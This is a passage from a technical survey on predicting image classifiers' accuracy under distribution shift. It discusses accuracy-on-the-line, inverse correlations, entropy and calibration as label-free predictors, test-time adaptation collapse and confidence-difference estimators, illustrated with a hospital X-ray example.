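The slope is α/γ. It is 0.6, for example, if the class centres move to 60% of their former distance while the spread stays the same. The remaining term is each classifier's deviation from the line, and it depends on how far the random direction Δ happens to point along θ. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the deviation is small. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no larger than

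(β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

For β/γσ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.27 in 100 dimensions and 0.027 in 10,000. A classifier with an in-distribution accuracy of 95% and a slope of 0.6 would have an out-of-distribution accuracy between 76% and 90% in 100 dimensions, and between 83.1% and 84.5% in 10,000.

The proof covers only linear classifiers, although nearest neighbours and random features followed the same line in simulations. It also requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. Real shifts can break this condition by changing the features that networks rely on.

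### Effective robustness and the need for labels

Some networks lie above the line. Taori and colleagues introduced the term effective robustness in 2020 for a network's out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

effective robustness = a_T − Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(a_S) + offset)

The line above predicts 77.9% out-of-distribution accuracy for a network with 90% in-distribution accuracy. If the network reaches 82%, its effective robustness is about 4 points. A second network with accuracies of 95% and 84% has almost none, but it is the better choice for the target data. Effective robustness is therefore a poor criterion for selecting a model. It is meant for judging whether a training method helps with the shift beyond raising accuracy generally.

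A network can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Miller and colleagues note that mixing a classifier's answers with random guesses moves its accuracies along a straight line on percentage axes, but along a curve on probit axes. If a two-class network with accuracies of 95% in distribution and 83.8% out of distribution answers half the cases by coin toss, its accuracies drop to 72.5% and 66.9%. For an in-distribution accuracy of 72.5%, the line fitted on probit axes predicts 64.0%, so the coin tosses add nearly 3 points of effective robustness.

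Pretraining on broader data sometimes gave more useful gains. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or FMoW stayed on the usual line, with higher accuracy both in and out of distribution. On iWildCam, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10 were above the line, presumably because they had no special fit to the source data to lose.

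A hospital can rank networks by in-distribution accuracy if it assumes only that the line rises. To predict a network's accuracy on a target set, it also needs the line's slope and offset, which differ from one target set to another. A network with 95% accuracy in distribution would reach 84% with a slope of 0.6 but 91% with a slope of 0.8, and the hospital can't tell from in-distribution accuracy alone which slope applies. Fitting the line takes several networks and labelled target images. With those labels the hospital could measure the candidates' accuracy directly, so a fitted line is mostly useful for later networks, or for another shift similar enough to have the same line. Methods based on agreement between networks are designed to estimate the slope and offset without labels.

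### Where the line breaks down

Adding independent Gaussian noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44. A possible explanation, based on the model with normal distributions, is that images vary much more in some directions, such as overall brightness, than in others, such as fine texture. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so it swamps the directions with little natural variation and barely affects the rest. Two networks with equal in-distribution accuracy can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy, depending on which directions they use. Miller and colleagues tested this by giving the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, and R² rose to 0.93.

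The relation is weakest on Camelyon17, which resembles the example of the hospitals. The dataset contains small patches from slides of lymph node tissue, and the task is to detect tumours in slides from a hospital that did not contribute to the training data. The hospitals differ in how they stain and scan the tissue. Among networks with an in-distribution accuracy of 95%, out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. The R² between the two accuracies was 0.40. Averaging each network over ten training runs left it at 0.39, so random variation between runs does not explain the weak relation. Pretraining on ImageNet lowered R² to 0.05.

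Randomly varying the colours of the training images, to imitate differences in staining, raised R² to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over runs. Out-of-distribution accuracy also rose. This fits the view that the networks had been relying on stain colour to different degrees, which hardly affected their accuracy at familiar hospitals.

The small number of slides may also contribute to the poor fit. The target set has 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so the set may contain far less information than its size suggests. Miller and colleagues imitated this by building test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of a few photographs of airplanes and cats. The fit was poor with few originals, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of originals grew.

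Carelessly splitting images into training and test sets can also destroy the relation. Wildlife cameras take pictures in bursts, and an early version of iWildCam split its pictures at random between training data and held-out source data, so many held-out pictures were near copies of training pictures. The pretrained networks then all had high in-distribution accuracy, while their out-of-distribution accuracy varied widely. A later version split the pictures by date, and the correlation was much stronger. Putting scans of the same patient in both the training and test data for a diagnostic model would create the same problem.

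### A test on 172 pairs of data sets

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested how generally the line holds. Starting from nine network designs pretrained on ImageNet, they trained more than 31,000 networks, each on one of 36 data sets, with different settings and amounts of data. They then tested each network on the other data sets with the same classes. The 36 data sets cover ten tasks and form 172 pairs of source and target data.

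They computed Spearman's ρ separately for each pair and averaged the results so that every task had the same weight. This avoids mixing test sets, which complicates the 2021 survey, and matches the situation of someone choosing among networks for one target set. The average correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution error was 0.49.

The average hides several patterns, which depend mainly on the task. The error rates in the table are averages for DeiT, the design that did best overall.

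| Task | Pairs | Relation between the two accuracies | In-distribution error | Out-of-distribution error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DomainNet (photographs, drawings, clip art) | 30 | clear | 31.6% | 70.3% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 12 | clear | 13.1% | 34.1% |
| FMoW | 1 | clear | 46.8% | 54.3% |
| iWildCam | 1 | clear | 27.5% | 28.9% |
| RxRx1 (cells under a microscope) | 1 | clear | 92.5% | 93.9% |
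| PACS | 12 | clear for some pairs, vertical for others | 3.3% | 33.3% |
| VLCS | 12 | clear for some pairs, vertical for others | 11.8% | 32.8% |
| SVIRO (computer-generated car interiors) | 90 | almost always vertical | 1.4% | 21.9% |
| Camelyon17 | 1 | vertical | 2.2% | 15.6% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife at four locations) | 12 | none, or all networks fail | 12.7% | 66.1% |

"Vertical" means that networks with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy had very different out-of-distribution accuracies. Five of the ten tasks show a clear relation between the two accuracies, but they contain only 45 of the 172 pairs. SVIRO alone contributes 90 pairs, so the relation looks rarer when counted by pairs than by tasks. Neither count measures how often the relation would hold for a new hospital.

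In-distribution error on SVIRO and Camelyon17 is so low that it barely distinguishes one network from another. Wenzel and colleagues doubt that this fully explains why in-distribution accuracy is a poor predictor there. They argue that if the source data were merely too easy, the same networks should be best on every target set, but the ranking looked largely random from one source-target pair to the next.

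In-distribution accuracy was a much better predictor when designs were compared over all tasks together. DeiT had the lowest average error both in distribution (10.1%) and out of distribution (36.4%), and DenseNet had the highest (14.5% and 44.3%). Apart from ties, the nine designs ranked in the same order by both errors. In-distribution accuracy can therefore be a good guide to which design to use in general, even when it is a mediocre guide to which of thirty trained networks will work best in Guangzhou.

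Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether other measures improve the prediction. For each pair, they fitted a line from in-distribution to out-of-distribution error and correlated the other measures with the part of out-of-distribution error that the line did not explain. Error on artificially corrupted source images had a correlation of 0.44 with out-of-distribution error, almost as high as that of in-distribution error. Its correlation with the unexplained part was only 0.01, because it measured much the same thing as in-distribution error. Resistance to adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image designed to cause mistakes, also added almost nothing. Calibration on the source data did not predict out-of-distribution error, and the sign of its correlation changed between tasks.

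These results do not rule out target entropy as a useful addition, because the study did not include it.

Error on a different shifted data set was the best predictor, and it did add information beyond in-distribution error. The developers of the X-ray model, for example, could test their candidates on labelled images from a third region, say Chengdu, before choosing one for Guangzhou. This requires labels, but none from the hospital where the model will be used. The predictor worked within tasks whose data sets were different versions of the same problem, and it could not be tried on four of the ten tasks because they had no additional shifted set.

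### How the relation can reverse

Choosing a network by in-distribution accuracy is little better than choosing at random when the pattern is vertical. It is worse than random when the pattern slopes downward, because the network with the highest in-distribution accuracy then tends to be among the worst on the target data.

A small extension of the model with normal distributions shows how this can happen. Suppose each input has three features, all with a variance of 1. The core feature has a mean of y in both source and target data. The spurious feature has a mean of y in the source data but −y in the target data, as when a type of background switches from one class to the other. The third feature is pure noise. A classifier gives weight 1 to the core feature, t to the spurious one and r to the noise. The formula from step 1 above then gives

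Φ⁻¹(a_S) = (1 + t) / √(1 + t² + r²)

Φ⁻¹(a_T) = (1 − t) / √(1 + t² + r²)

| Weight on spurious feature (t) | Weight on noise (r) | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 74.4% | 58.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 84.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 92.1% | 50.0% |

The top three classifiers differ only in how much weight they put on noise, and they lie exactly on a rising line with a slope of (1 − t)/(1 + t), or one third. The classifiers with no weight on noise differ only in their use of the spurious feature, and for them higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The data are the same throughout, so the sign of the correlation depends on how the classifiers being compared differ. If most of them differ in general quality, the two accuracies will rise together even though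 all of the classifiers use a feature that fails on the target data.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that on Camelyon17, retraining a given network's last layer for longer generally raised in-distribution accuracy a little and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. They started with ten networks that differed only in their random training seed. For each network, they kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained the last layer with ten new seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

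The changes in accuracy on the source data were small, and the pattern was visible in some plots only when they were enlarged. Teney and colleagues therefore trained more classifiers with a method that penalises them for relying on the same features as each other. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies. Their out-of-distribution accuracy rose to a peak as in-distribution accuracy increased, then fell.

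The way researchers choose networks can hide this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten starting networks in one plot, the vertical pattern of the larger study replaced the falling trends. Many studies also discard every network whose in-distribution accuracy is below the maximum, so they can't find networks that are less accurate on the source data but more accurate elsewhere.

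The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the falling trends. The clearest of these come from networks deliberately trained to differ from each other. Few developers do this, so such networks would rarely be among the candidates. A hospital comparing finished models of different origins may be more likely to see the vertical pattern. The falling trend matters more to a developer deciding when to stop training.

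Ordinary training methods, with no such penalty, gave inverse correlations of varying strength on four of five further data sets. Two of these were waterbirds, an artificial set in which the background usually matches the type of bird in training, and WildTime-arXiv, where the data change naturally over time. On both, the training stage with the best in-distribution accuracy clearly did not have the best out-of-distribution accuracy.

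### Networks that memorise wrong labels

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, and varied the share of wrong labels. They trained every network until it fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones. The out-of-distribution digits had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but one fell as the other rose when many were wrong.

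A second experiment used satellite images in which the region of the world was a spurious clue to the label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks and compared three conditions:

- With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together, despite the spurious clue.
- With noise applied to the labels with a probability of 0.5, and networks that had memorised all of them, the relation was inverse.
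- With the same noise but networks that had not memorised everything, for example because training stopped early, the relation was positive again, though weaker than with clean labels.

To reproduce a wrong label, a network has to use something other than the features that determine the class. It can give small weights to many nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the label. These weights may do little harm on the source data, but their effects add up if a shift moves many of the nuisance features in an unfavourable direction at once.

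Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Let k be the number of nuisance features in use, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ (unrelated to the γ above) measure how strongly the shift pushes against those weights, σ the random variation in the shift, and C the highest score the classifier gives to any source input. If C is at most τγk, the chance that the shift turns a positive prediction negative is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

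Γ = k (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

If τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, then Γ is 0 with 20 nuisance features, and the theorem guarantees nothing. With 40 features, at least 71% of such predictions flip, and with 100, nearly all do.

In simulations with a linear classifier, enlarging a training set with noisy labels raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. If 10% of labels are wrong, a training set ten times as large has ten times as many errors to memorise.

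Wrong labels are common, particularly in data collected automatically from the web, and large networks can memorise them. But the reversal on the satellite images required a spurious clue, a very high rate of label noise and complete memorisation, and stopping training early was enough to prevent it. The experiments show one way the relation can fail, but not how often it does at the error rates of ordinary data sets.

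### How common inverse relations are

Wenzel and colleagues found no falling trend in any of the 172 pairs they studied, and they suggest that trade-offs between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy may be uncommon unless someone chooses the test set adversarially. Teney and colleagues concede that the frequency of such trade-offs is hard to estimate. The two groups disagree partly about whether the usual benchmarks are too mild to show them.

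If "mild" means a small loss of accuracy, the explanation does not fit the evidence well. DeiT's error rises from 32% to 70% on DomainNet, where the relation is still clear, but only from 2% to 16% on Camelyon17, where the relation is vertical. Wenzel and colleagues found no clear link across their tasks between the size of the loss and the strength of the correlation. Teney and colleagues had proposed that patterns go from rising to falling as shifts get larger, though they call this ordering informal. In the example with three features, the pattern depends on whether the shift reverses a clue that some networks use more than others.

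Most of the pairs in the large study change the image style, the place or the car model, and their makers did not design them to reverse a particular clue. Waterbirds contains a deliberately misleading clue, and the inverse relation appeared there with ordinary training. A collection with few data sets like Waterbirds will make inverse relations look rare, however common they are in practice.

The choice of benchmark doesn't fully explain how in-distribution accuracy relates to out-of-distribution accuracy. On Camelyon17, one study found a vertical pattern and another found falling trends, using the same hospitals but different networks. The spurious clue in the satellite images also didn't reverse the relation by itself.

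Out-of-distribution accuracy can also rise with in-distribution accuracy on a whole target set while falling on part of it. Teney and colleagues cite work by Kaplun and colleagues, who found a subset of CIFAR images on which classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Suppose 80% of the patients in Guangzhou resemble those in the source data and 20% have scans in which a familiar clue is misleading. One model is right for 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, and another is right for 90% and 40%. Overall accuracy is 76% for the first model and 80% for the second. Someone choosing by in-distribution accuracy would probably pick the second model, even though it is less accurate for one patient in five.

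## Mean entropy on the target data

Unlike in-distribution accuracy, mean entropy on the target images can suggest that a model will be less accurate in one city than another. Whether it varies with accuracy depends on how a network's predicted probabilities change on data unlike its training data.

### Why errors and spread-out probabilities go together

The last layer of a network divides the space of features into one region per class. On the border between two regions, the decision boundary, two classes have equal logits. When there are only two classes, the probability of the first depends only on the difference z between the logits:

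p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An X-ray close to the boundary, with a difference of 0.2, gets probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and an entropy of 0.69, almost the maximum. An X-ray far from the boundary, with a difference of 4, gets probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and an entropy of 0.09.

Networks also make more mistakes near the boundary. The classes tend to overlap there, and a small change in the image or a slightly misplaced boundary can put an X-ray on the wrong side. If a hospital's scanner blurs its images, many of them will move from the middle of a region towards its edge, so mean entropy rises and accuracy falls. Mean entropy reflects the drop in accuracy only if the shift leaves the misclassified images near the boundary. An image that moves deep into the wrong region is misclassified with low entropy.

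### The calibration argument

Calibration turns this tendency into an equation. If a network is calibrated on the target data, then among the images with confidence c it is right for a share c. Averaging over all images gives

accuracy = average of P(correct | confidence) = average confidence

Suppose a network's confidence is 0.9 on each of 60 images and 0.6 on each of 40 others. If the network is calibrated, it classifies 54 of the first group and 24 of the second correctly, so its accuracy is 78%, the same as its average confidence. A network whose accuracy equals its average confidence may still be uncalibrated, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others.

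A similar equation holds for entropy if the network is fully calibrated, meaning that the probabilities of all classes are right, not just the largest. Mean entropy then equals mean log loss, so the mean log loss can be computed without labels. The log loss on an image is −log of the probability that the network gave to the true class, and ordinary training minimises it. Among images with probabilities p_1, …, p_K, class k is the true one for a share p_k, so their average log loss is −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is their entropy.

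Log loss usually falls as accuracy rises, but it does not determine accuracy. The three networks below each choose between two classes and are perfectly calibrated.

| Network | Confidence | Accuracy | Mean entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.8 for every image | 80% | 0.50 |
| Q | 1.0 for 60% of images, 0.5 for the rest | 80% | 0.28 |
| R | 1.0 for 50% of images, 0.5 for the rest | 75% | 0.35 |

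P and Q are equally accurate but have very different entropies, and R has a lower entropy than P although it is less accurate. A calibrated two-class network with a mean entropy of 0.35 can have any accuracy from 75% to 89%. Without a conversion fitted on labelled data, entropy therefore gives only a ranking, which can be wrong even with perfect calibration.

### Changing the entropy without changing the predictions

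Doubling all logits, as in the earlier example, is the same as halving the temperature, a positive number T that divides every logit. Three logits of 2, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 and an entropy of about 0.67. Halving the temperature changes the logits to 4, 0 and 0, the probabilities to 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the entropy to about 0.18, but the predicted class stays the same. A developer could therefore move a network to the top or bottom of an entropy ranking by choosing T, without changing any predicted class.

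Ordinary choices in training have much the same effect. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compare several that developers use to reduce overconfidence. One is label smoothing, which replaces the label y, a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, with

(1 − λ) y + λ/K

With ten classes and λ = 0.05, the value they use, label smoothing sets the target to 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others. A network that reproduced these targets exactly would have an entropy of 0.28 on every image, compared with zero for a perfect fit to ordinary labels. Entropy regularisation directly rewards high entropy during training. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, so training pushes their probabilities less strongly towards 0 or 1. If a hospital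 compares a model trained in one of these ways with a model trained on plain log loss, part of the difference in entropy comes from the training loss.

Mean entropy also depends on how long a network is trained. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained ten networks on CIFAR-10. After 10 passes through the data, the networks classified 98% of the training images correctly. Between 10 and 100 passes, their accuracy rose only from 82% to 83% on held-out images and stayed at 57% on CINIC-10. Their confidence kept rising, because larger weights reduce the training loss even when almost every training image is already classified correctly. Judged by their lower entropy, the networks would seem to have improved much more than they did.

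Differences between designs can make a less accurate model rank above a more accurate one. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) measured the calibration of six designs on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was underconfident, with an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an expected calibration error of 0.038. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so the Vision Transformer's average confidence was at least 78.0%. ConvNeXt's must have been close to 76.8% if it was underconfident at every confidence level. Ranking the two by average confidence would put the less accurate Vision Transformer first, and ranking them by entropy would probably do the same.

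The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which uses the temperature T that minimises the log loss on held-out source data. It reduced the calibration error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt's average confidence was then at least 84.6% and the Vision Transformer's at most 83.9%, so average confidence ranked the two models correctly. These results are for source data, but the same T may not suit the target data.

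The 2021 survey largely avoided these problems because its main networks for each data set shared a design, a loss and a training length. Models from different developers may differ in any of these, so entropy would probably predict accuracy less well for a hospital choosing among such models than it did in the survey.

### Confident mistakes under shift

Ovadia and colleagues reported in 2019 that calibration worsens when data shift. In the networks of that period, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the predicted probabilities on the target data understated the loss of accuracy. More recently, Hekler and colleagues tested their six designs on ImageNet-V2. The calibration error of the older designs rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that of the newer ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups, but the newer networks had started out underconfident, so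 the change brought them closer to calibration.

A ranking by entropy would still hold if every network became overconfident to the same degree. In these tests the change was small for the newer networks and large for the older ones, so the ranking would place the most overconfident networks too high. Temperature scaling on source data does not reliably fix this. For EVA, another of the newer designs, it made calibration on heavily corrupted images worse than no correction, by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and 0.034 at the highest.

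Roschewitz and colleagues tested 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including changes of scanner and tissue stain. Label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the best-calibrated raw probabilities on the shifted data, and networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on the source data, so developers who tune calibration on source data alone may choose the wrong method.

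A spurious correlation can make a network confidently wrong, as with the blond men in CelebA. Şimşek and colleagues found the same problem among low-entropy mistakes on CIFAR images. For example, networks that have learned to associate water with ships mistake aeroplanes photographed over the sea for ships.

Entropy cannot reveal such mistakes, because it does not depend on which class has the high probability. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) states this as a lemma for two classes. Changing the sign of the logit z swaps the probabilities p and 1 − p, which leaves the entropy unchanged. If one network has 95% accuracy and another gives the opposite answer to every image with equal confidence, the second has 5% accuracy but the same mean entropy. Real shifts are rarely that extreme, but a misleading clue can cause the same reversal on part of the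 target data.

How much this matters depends on the shift. On the three target sets that Şimşek and colleagues studied (CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10), most of the lost accuracy came from images with high entropy, for which the networks spread their predicted probability over several classes. These sets contain ordinary photographs with no misleading clue deliberately built in. On a set like the one of blond men, confident mistakes could account for most of the loss.

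### Collapse onto one class

Mean entropy fails most extremely when a network predicts the same class for every image with full confidence. Its mean entropy is then zero, the best possible score, but its accuracy is just the share of images in that class. An X-ray model that always predicts "no pneumonia" is right for 80% of patients if 20% have pneumonia, and for 40% if 60% do.

A distribution shift can make a network predict one class too often. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on tissue patches from one Camelyon17 hospital and applied them to patches from others. A network trained at hospital 2 classified 85.0% of the patches from hospital 5 as normal, although only 49.6% were, so at least 35% of its predictions were wrong. Nielen and colleagues explain that the shift had moved many tumour patches across the decision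 boundary, where they merged with the cluster of normal ones. Many of these patches may lie well inside the wrong region and have low entropy.

Mean entropy can't detect such a collapse, because it averages the entropy of each image's prediction regardless of whether all the images were assigned the same class. The share of images assigned to each class can reveal the collapse without labels, if the expected shares are roughly known.

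### When a method minimises the entropy

Complete collapse is rare in networks left unchanged after training, but it is a well-known risk of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network on unlabelled target data. The best-known method, from *Tent* (2020), computes the entropy of the predictions for each batch of target images, then changes a small set of weights to lower that entropy. These weights rescale and shift the features inside the network. The method is based on the observation that predictions with lower entropy are more often right.

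Lowering the entropy may draw images towards the correct class, but it may instead make wrong predictions more confident or give every image the same label. The objective does not distinguish between these outcomes. *Tent* notes that minimising entropy on a single image has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the most probable class. After adaptation, a low mean entropy mostly shows that the optimisation worked, and it is no longer independent evidence of accuracy.

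Accuracy typically rises at first and then falls. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent for up to 50,000 steps on many corrupted versions of ImageNet. In over 98% of cases, the features formed tighter clusters both while accuracy rose and while it fell. At first the clusters stayed close to the average features of the corresponding classes in clean images, but later they drifted away, and the further they drifted, the more accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.79).

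Most of the early gains remain without the images that the network already classifies correctly. When Press and colleagues removed all of those from the images used for adaptation, accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they removed none. This suggests that adaptation helps by tightening clusters. If so, it will do harm when a cluster contains images of several classes, as in the tissue patches from hospital 5.

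Nielen and colleagues measured the predicted classes before and after entropy minimisation. The table shows the class with the largest share after adaptation.

| Source and target data | Class | True share | Predicted share before | Predicted share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital 2, hospital 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2, hospital 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
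| ImageNet, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, dense fog | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Adaptation corrected a mild imbalance at hospital 4, but at hospital 5 it turned a severe imbalance into complete collapse, and accuracy ended at 49.6%. On the fog images, 99.3% of the final predictions were "geyser" but only 0.2% of the images show one, so at most 0.9% of the predictions can have been right. Both collapsed networks would do very well in a ranking by entropy.

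Averages can hide these cases. Tent raised the mean accuracy of one design over all pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals from 87.4% to 87.9% (with both classes counted equally), even though it left the network near 50% on a substantial fraction of the pairs. Nielen and colleagues reached 96.5% by giving less weight to images in classes that the network predicts too often. Entropy minimisation can also help considerably without this reweighting. On heavily corrupted ImageNet images, Tent raised the accuracy of a Vision Transformer from 39.8% to 51.9% when it adapted to each type of corruption separately, but lowered it to 33.1% when the types were mixed.

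*RDumb* (2023) shows that even a linear classifier in two dimensions can collapse. In its example, the shift adds noise almost at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. Entropy minimisation first finds a direction with high accuracy, but then moves past it because the noise allows even more confident predictions. Some methods therefore treat very low entropy as a sign of collapse. The method in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the original weights when the average drops below a threshold.

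Anyone who uses entropy to predict accuracy should compute it before adaptation, and should not compare adapted networks with unadapted ones. Press and colleagues use the adaptation itself to predict accuracy. They adapt a network for 1,000 steps and count how many of 1,000 images change their predicted class, giving more weight to images with high initial confidence. Many changes suggest that the initial clusters were poor and that accuracy was therefore low. They convert the weighted count to an accuracy using a curve fitted on labelled ImageNet images, both clean and corrupted. Across 23 data sets, the mean absolute error was 5.75 points, against about 8.2 for the best competing method. The estimate is for the network before adaptation, and it depends on the fitted curve also holding for the new shift.

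### One prediction or a whole data set

Entropy can be used to find predictions that may be wrong or to choose between models, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A radiologist deciding which of a model's predictions to check only needs entropy to be higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. A hospital choosing a model compares average entropy over whole data sets.

The evidence for the first use is good. Press and colleagues report that a network classified 45% of a set of noisy ImageNet images correctly. Mean entropy was 1.85 on the correctly classified images and 2.84 on the whole set, which implies a mean of about 3.65 on the misclassified ones. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) compared nine scores by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction is scored as more likely to be wrong than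 a randomly chosen right one. On held-out source images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, entropy was on average 0.002 behind the best score in each setting, the smallest average gap of the nine.

Entropy did somewhat worse, 0.025 behind the best, at separating source images from images of another data set. This task differs from finding mistakes because many images in the other data set showed things outside the network's classes, so no prediction for them could have been right. Neither result shows how well entropy finds mistakes when the classes stay the same but the images shift, which is what Press and colleagues' figures measure.

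Entropy can separate a network's right predictions from its wrong ones and still fail to identify the more accurate of two networks. Suppose network A is right for 70% of images, with an entropy of 0.05 on those and 0.30 on the rest. Network B is right for 90%, with an entropy of 0.35 on those and 0.90 on the rest. Within each network, entropy separates right from wrong predictions perfectly. But A's mean entropy is 0.125 and B's is 0.405, so ranking the networks from lowest to highest mean entropy puts the less accurate one first. Entropy could also rank data sets perfectly but be useless for deciding which predictions to check, if a network gave every image in a data set the same entropy and gave harder data sets a higher one.

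For whole data sets, the survey's average correlation of 0.734 is the main evidence on ranking networks, though it partly reflects the ranking of test sets as well. Şimşek and colleagues provide a small example of ranking test sets alone. For each image, they averaged the probabilities from their ten networks and computed the entropy of that average. They then averaged the entropy over the course of training.

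| Data set | Mean entropy | Accuracy after 100 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, held-out images | 0.357 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% |

Ranking the data sets by mean entropy puts the easiest and the hardest in the right places but swaps the middle two, which differ by only two points in accuracy. The rank correlation between low entropy and accuracy is 0.8. A random ordering of four data sets would do at least as well one time in six, so this is weak evidence by itself. It is consistent with the expectation that entropy predicts accuracy better when the networks stay the same and only the data change.

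### Why source entropy adds so little

In the survey, source entropy added little information beyond in-distribution accuracy, because networks are trained with labels on the source data. Vedantam and colleagues computed source entropy on the training images, where a confident wrong answer greatly increases the loss. A prediction that gives the true class a probability of 0.01 has a log loss of 4.6, while one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of only 0.7. To reduce the loss, a network has to move probability to the true class, which eventually lowers entropy and raises accuracy. Training does not link confidence to accuracy in this way on the target data.

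Source entropy still does not always track in-distribution accuracy. A network that memorises its training images has almost no entropy on them, regardless of its accuracy on held-out images, and label smoothing raises source entropy without necessarily lowering accuracy. In such cases source entropy is a worse predictor of out-of-distribution accuracy than in-distribution accuracy, which a developer with labelled source data can measure directly.

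## Scores that correct raw confidence

Mean confidence and mean entropy both depend on how extreme a network's probabilities generally are. Several methods correct for this using labelled source data, which show how far the network's confidence is from its accuracy on familiar images. Neither average can detect when a network predicts one class for almost every image, so other scores also measure how evenly the network spreads its predictions over the classes.

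Take a network that classifies eight of ten held-out source images correctly, with these confidences on them and on ten target images:

| Images | Confidences | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.858 |
| Target | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.90, 0.85, 0.78, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.770 |

Mean confidence predicts a target accuracy of 77%. This is probably too high, because mean confidence is nearly six points above accuracy on the source data.

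### Subtracting the drop in confidence

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, propose a simple correction, the difference of confidences (DoC). It assumes that accuracy falls by as much as mean confidence does:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (source mean confidence − target mean confidence)

In the example, this gives 80 − (85.8 − 77.0) = 71.2%. The estimate is exact if the network's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by the same amount on both sets. If overconfidence grows under the shift, as it did in the older networks described above, the estimate is still too high.

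A regression can account for a gap between confidence and accuracy that grows under distribution shift. Guillory and colleagues corrupt the source images artificially, for example with blur. They know the labels of the corrupted images, so they can fit a line that predicts the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence. A slope above one means that accuracy falls faster than confidence. They also fit lines using the change in mean entropy and several distances between source and target features.

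They tested networks with twelve different architectures, trained on ImageNet, on six target sets with natural shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. They also tested them on types of corruption they had not used for fitting. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Predictor | Natural shifts | Unseen corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source accuracy, assuming no loss | 23 | 33 |
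| Maximum mean discrepancy (a distance between features) | 10 | below 7.6 |
| Mean confidence | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Change in mean entropy, with regression | 7.5 | below 7.6 |
| DoC, plain subtraction | 7.2 | below 7.6 |
| DoC, with regression | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Fréchet distance between features | above 9.2 | 3.9 |

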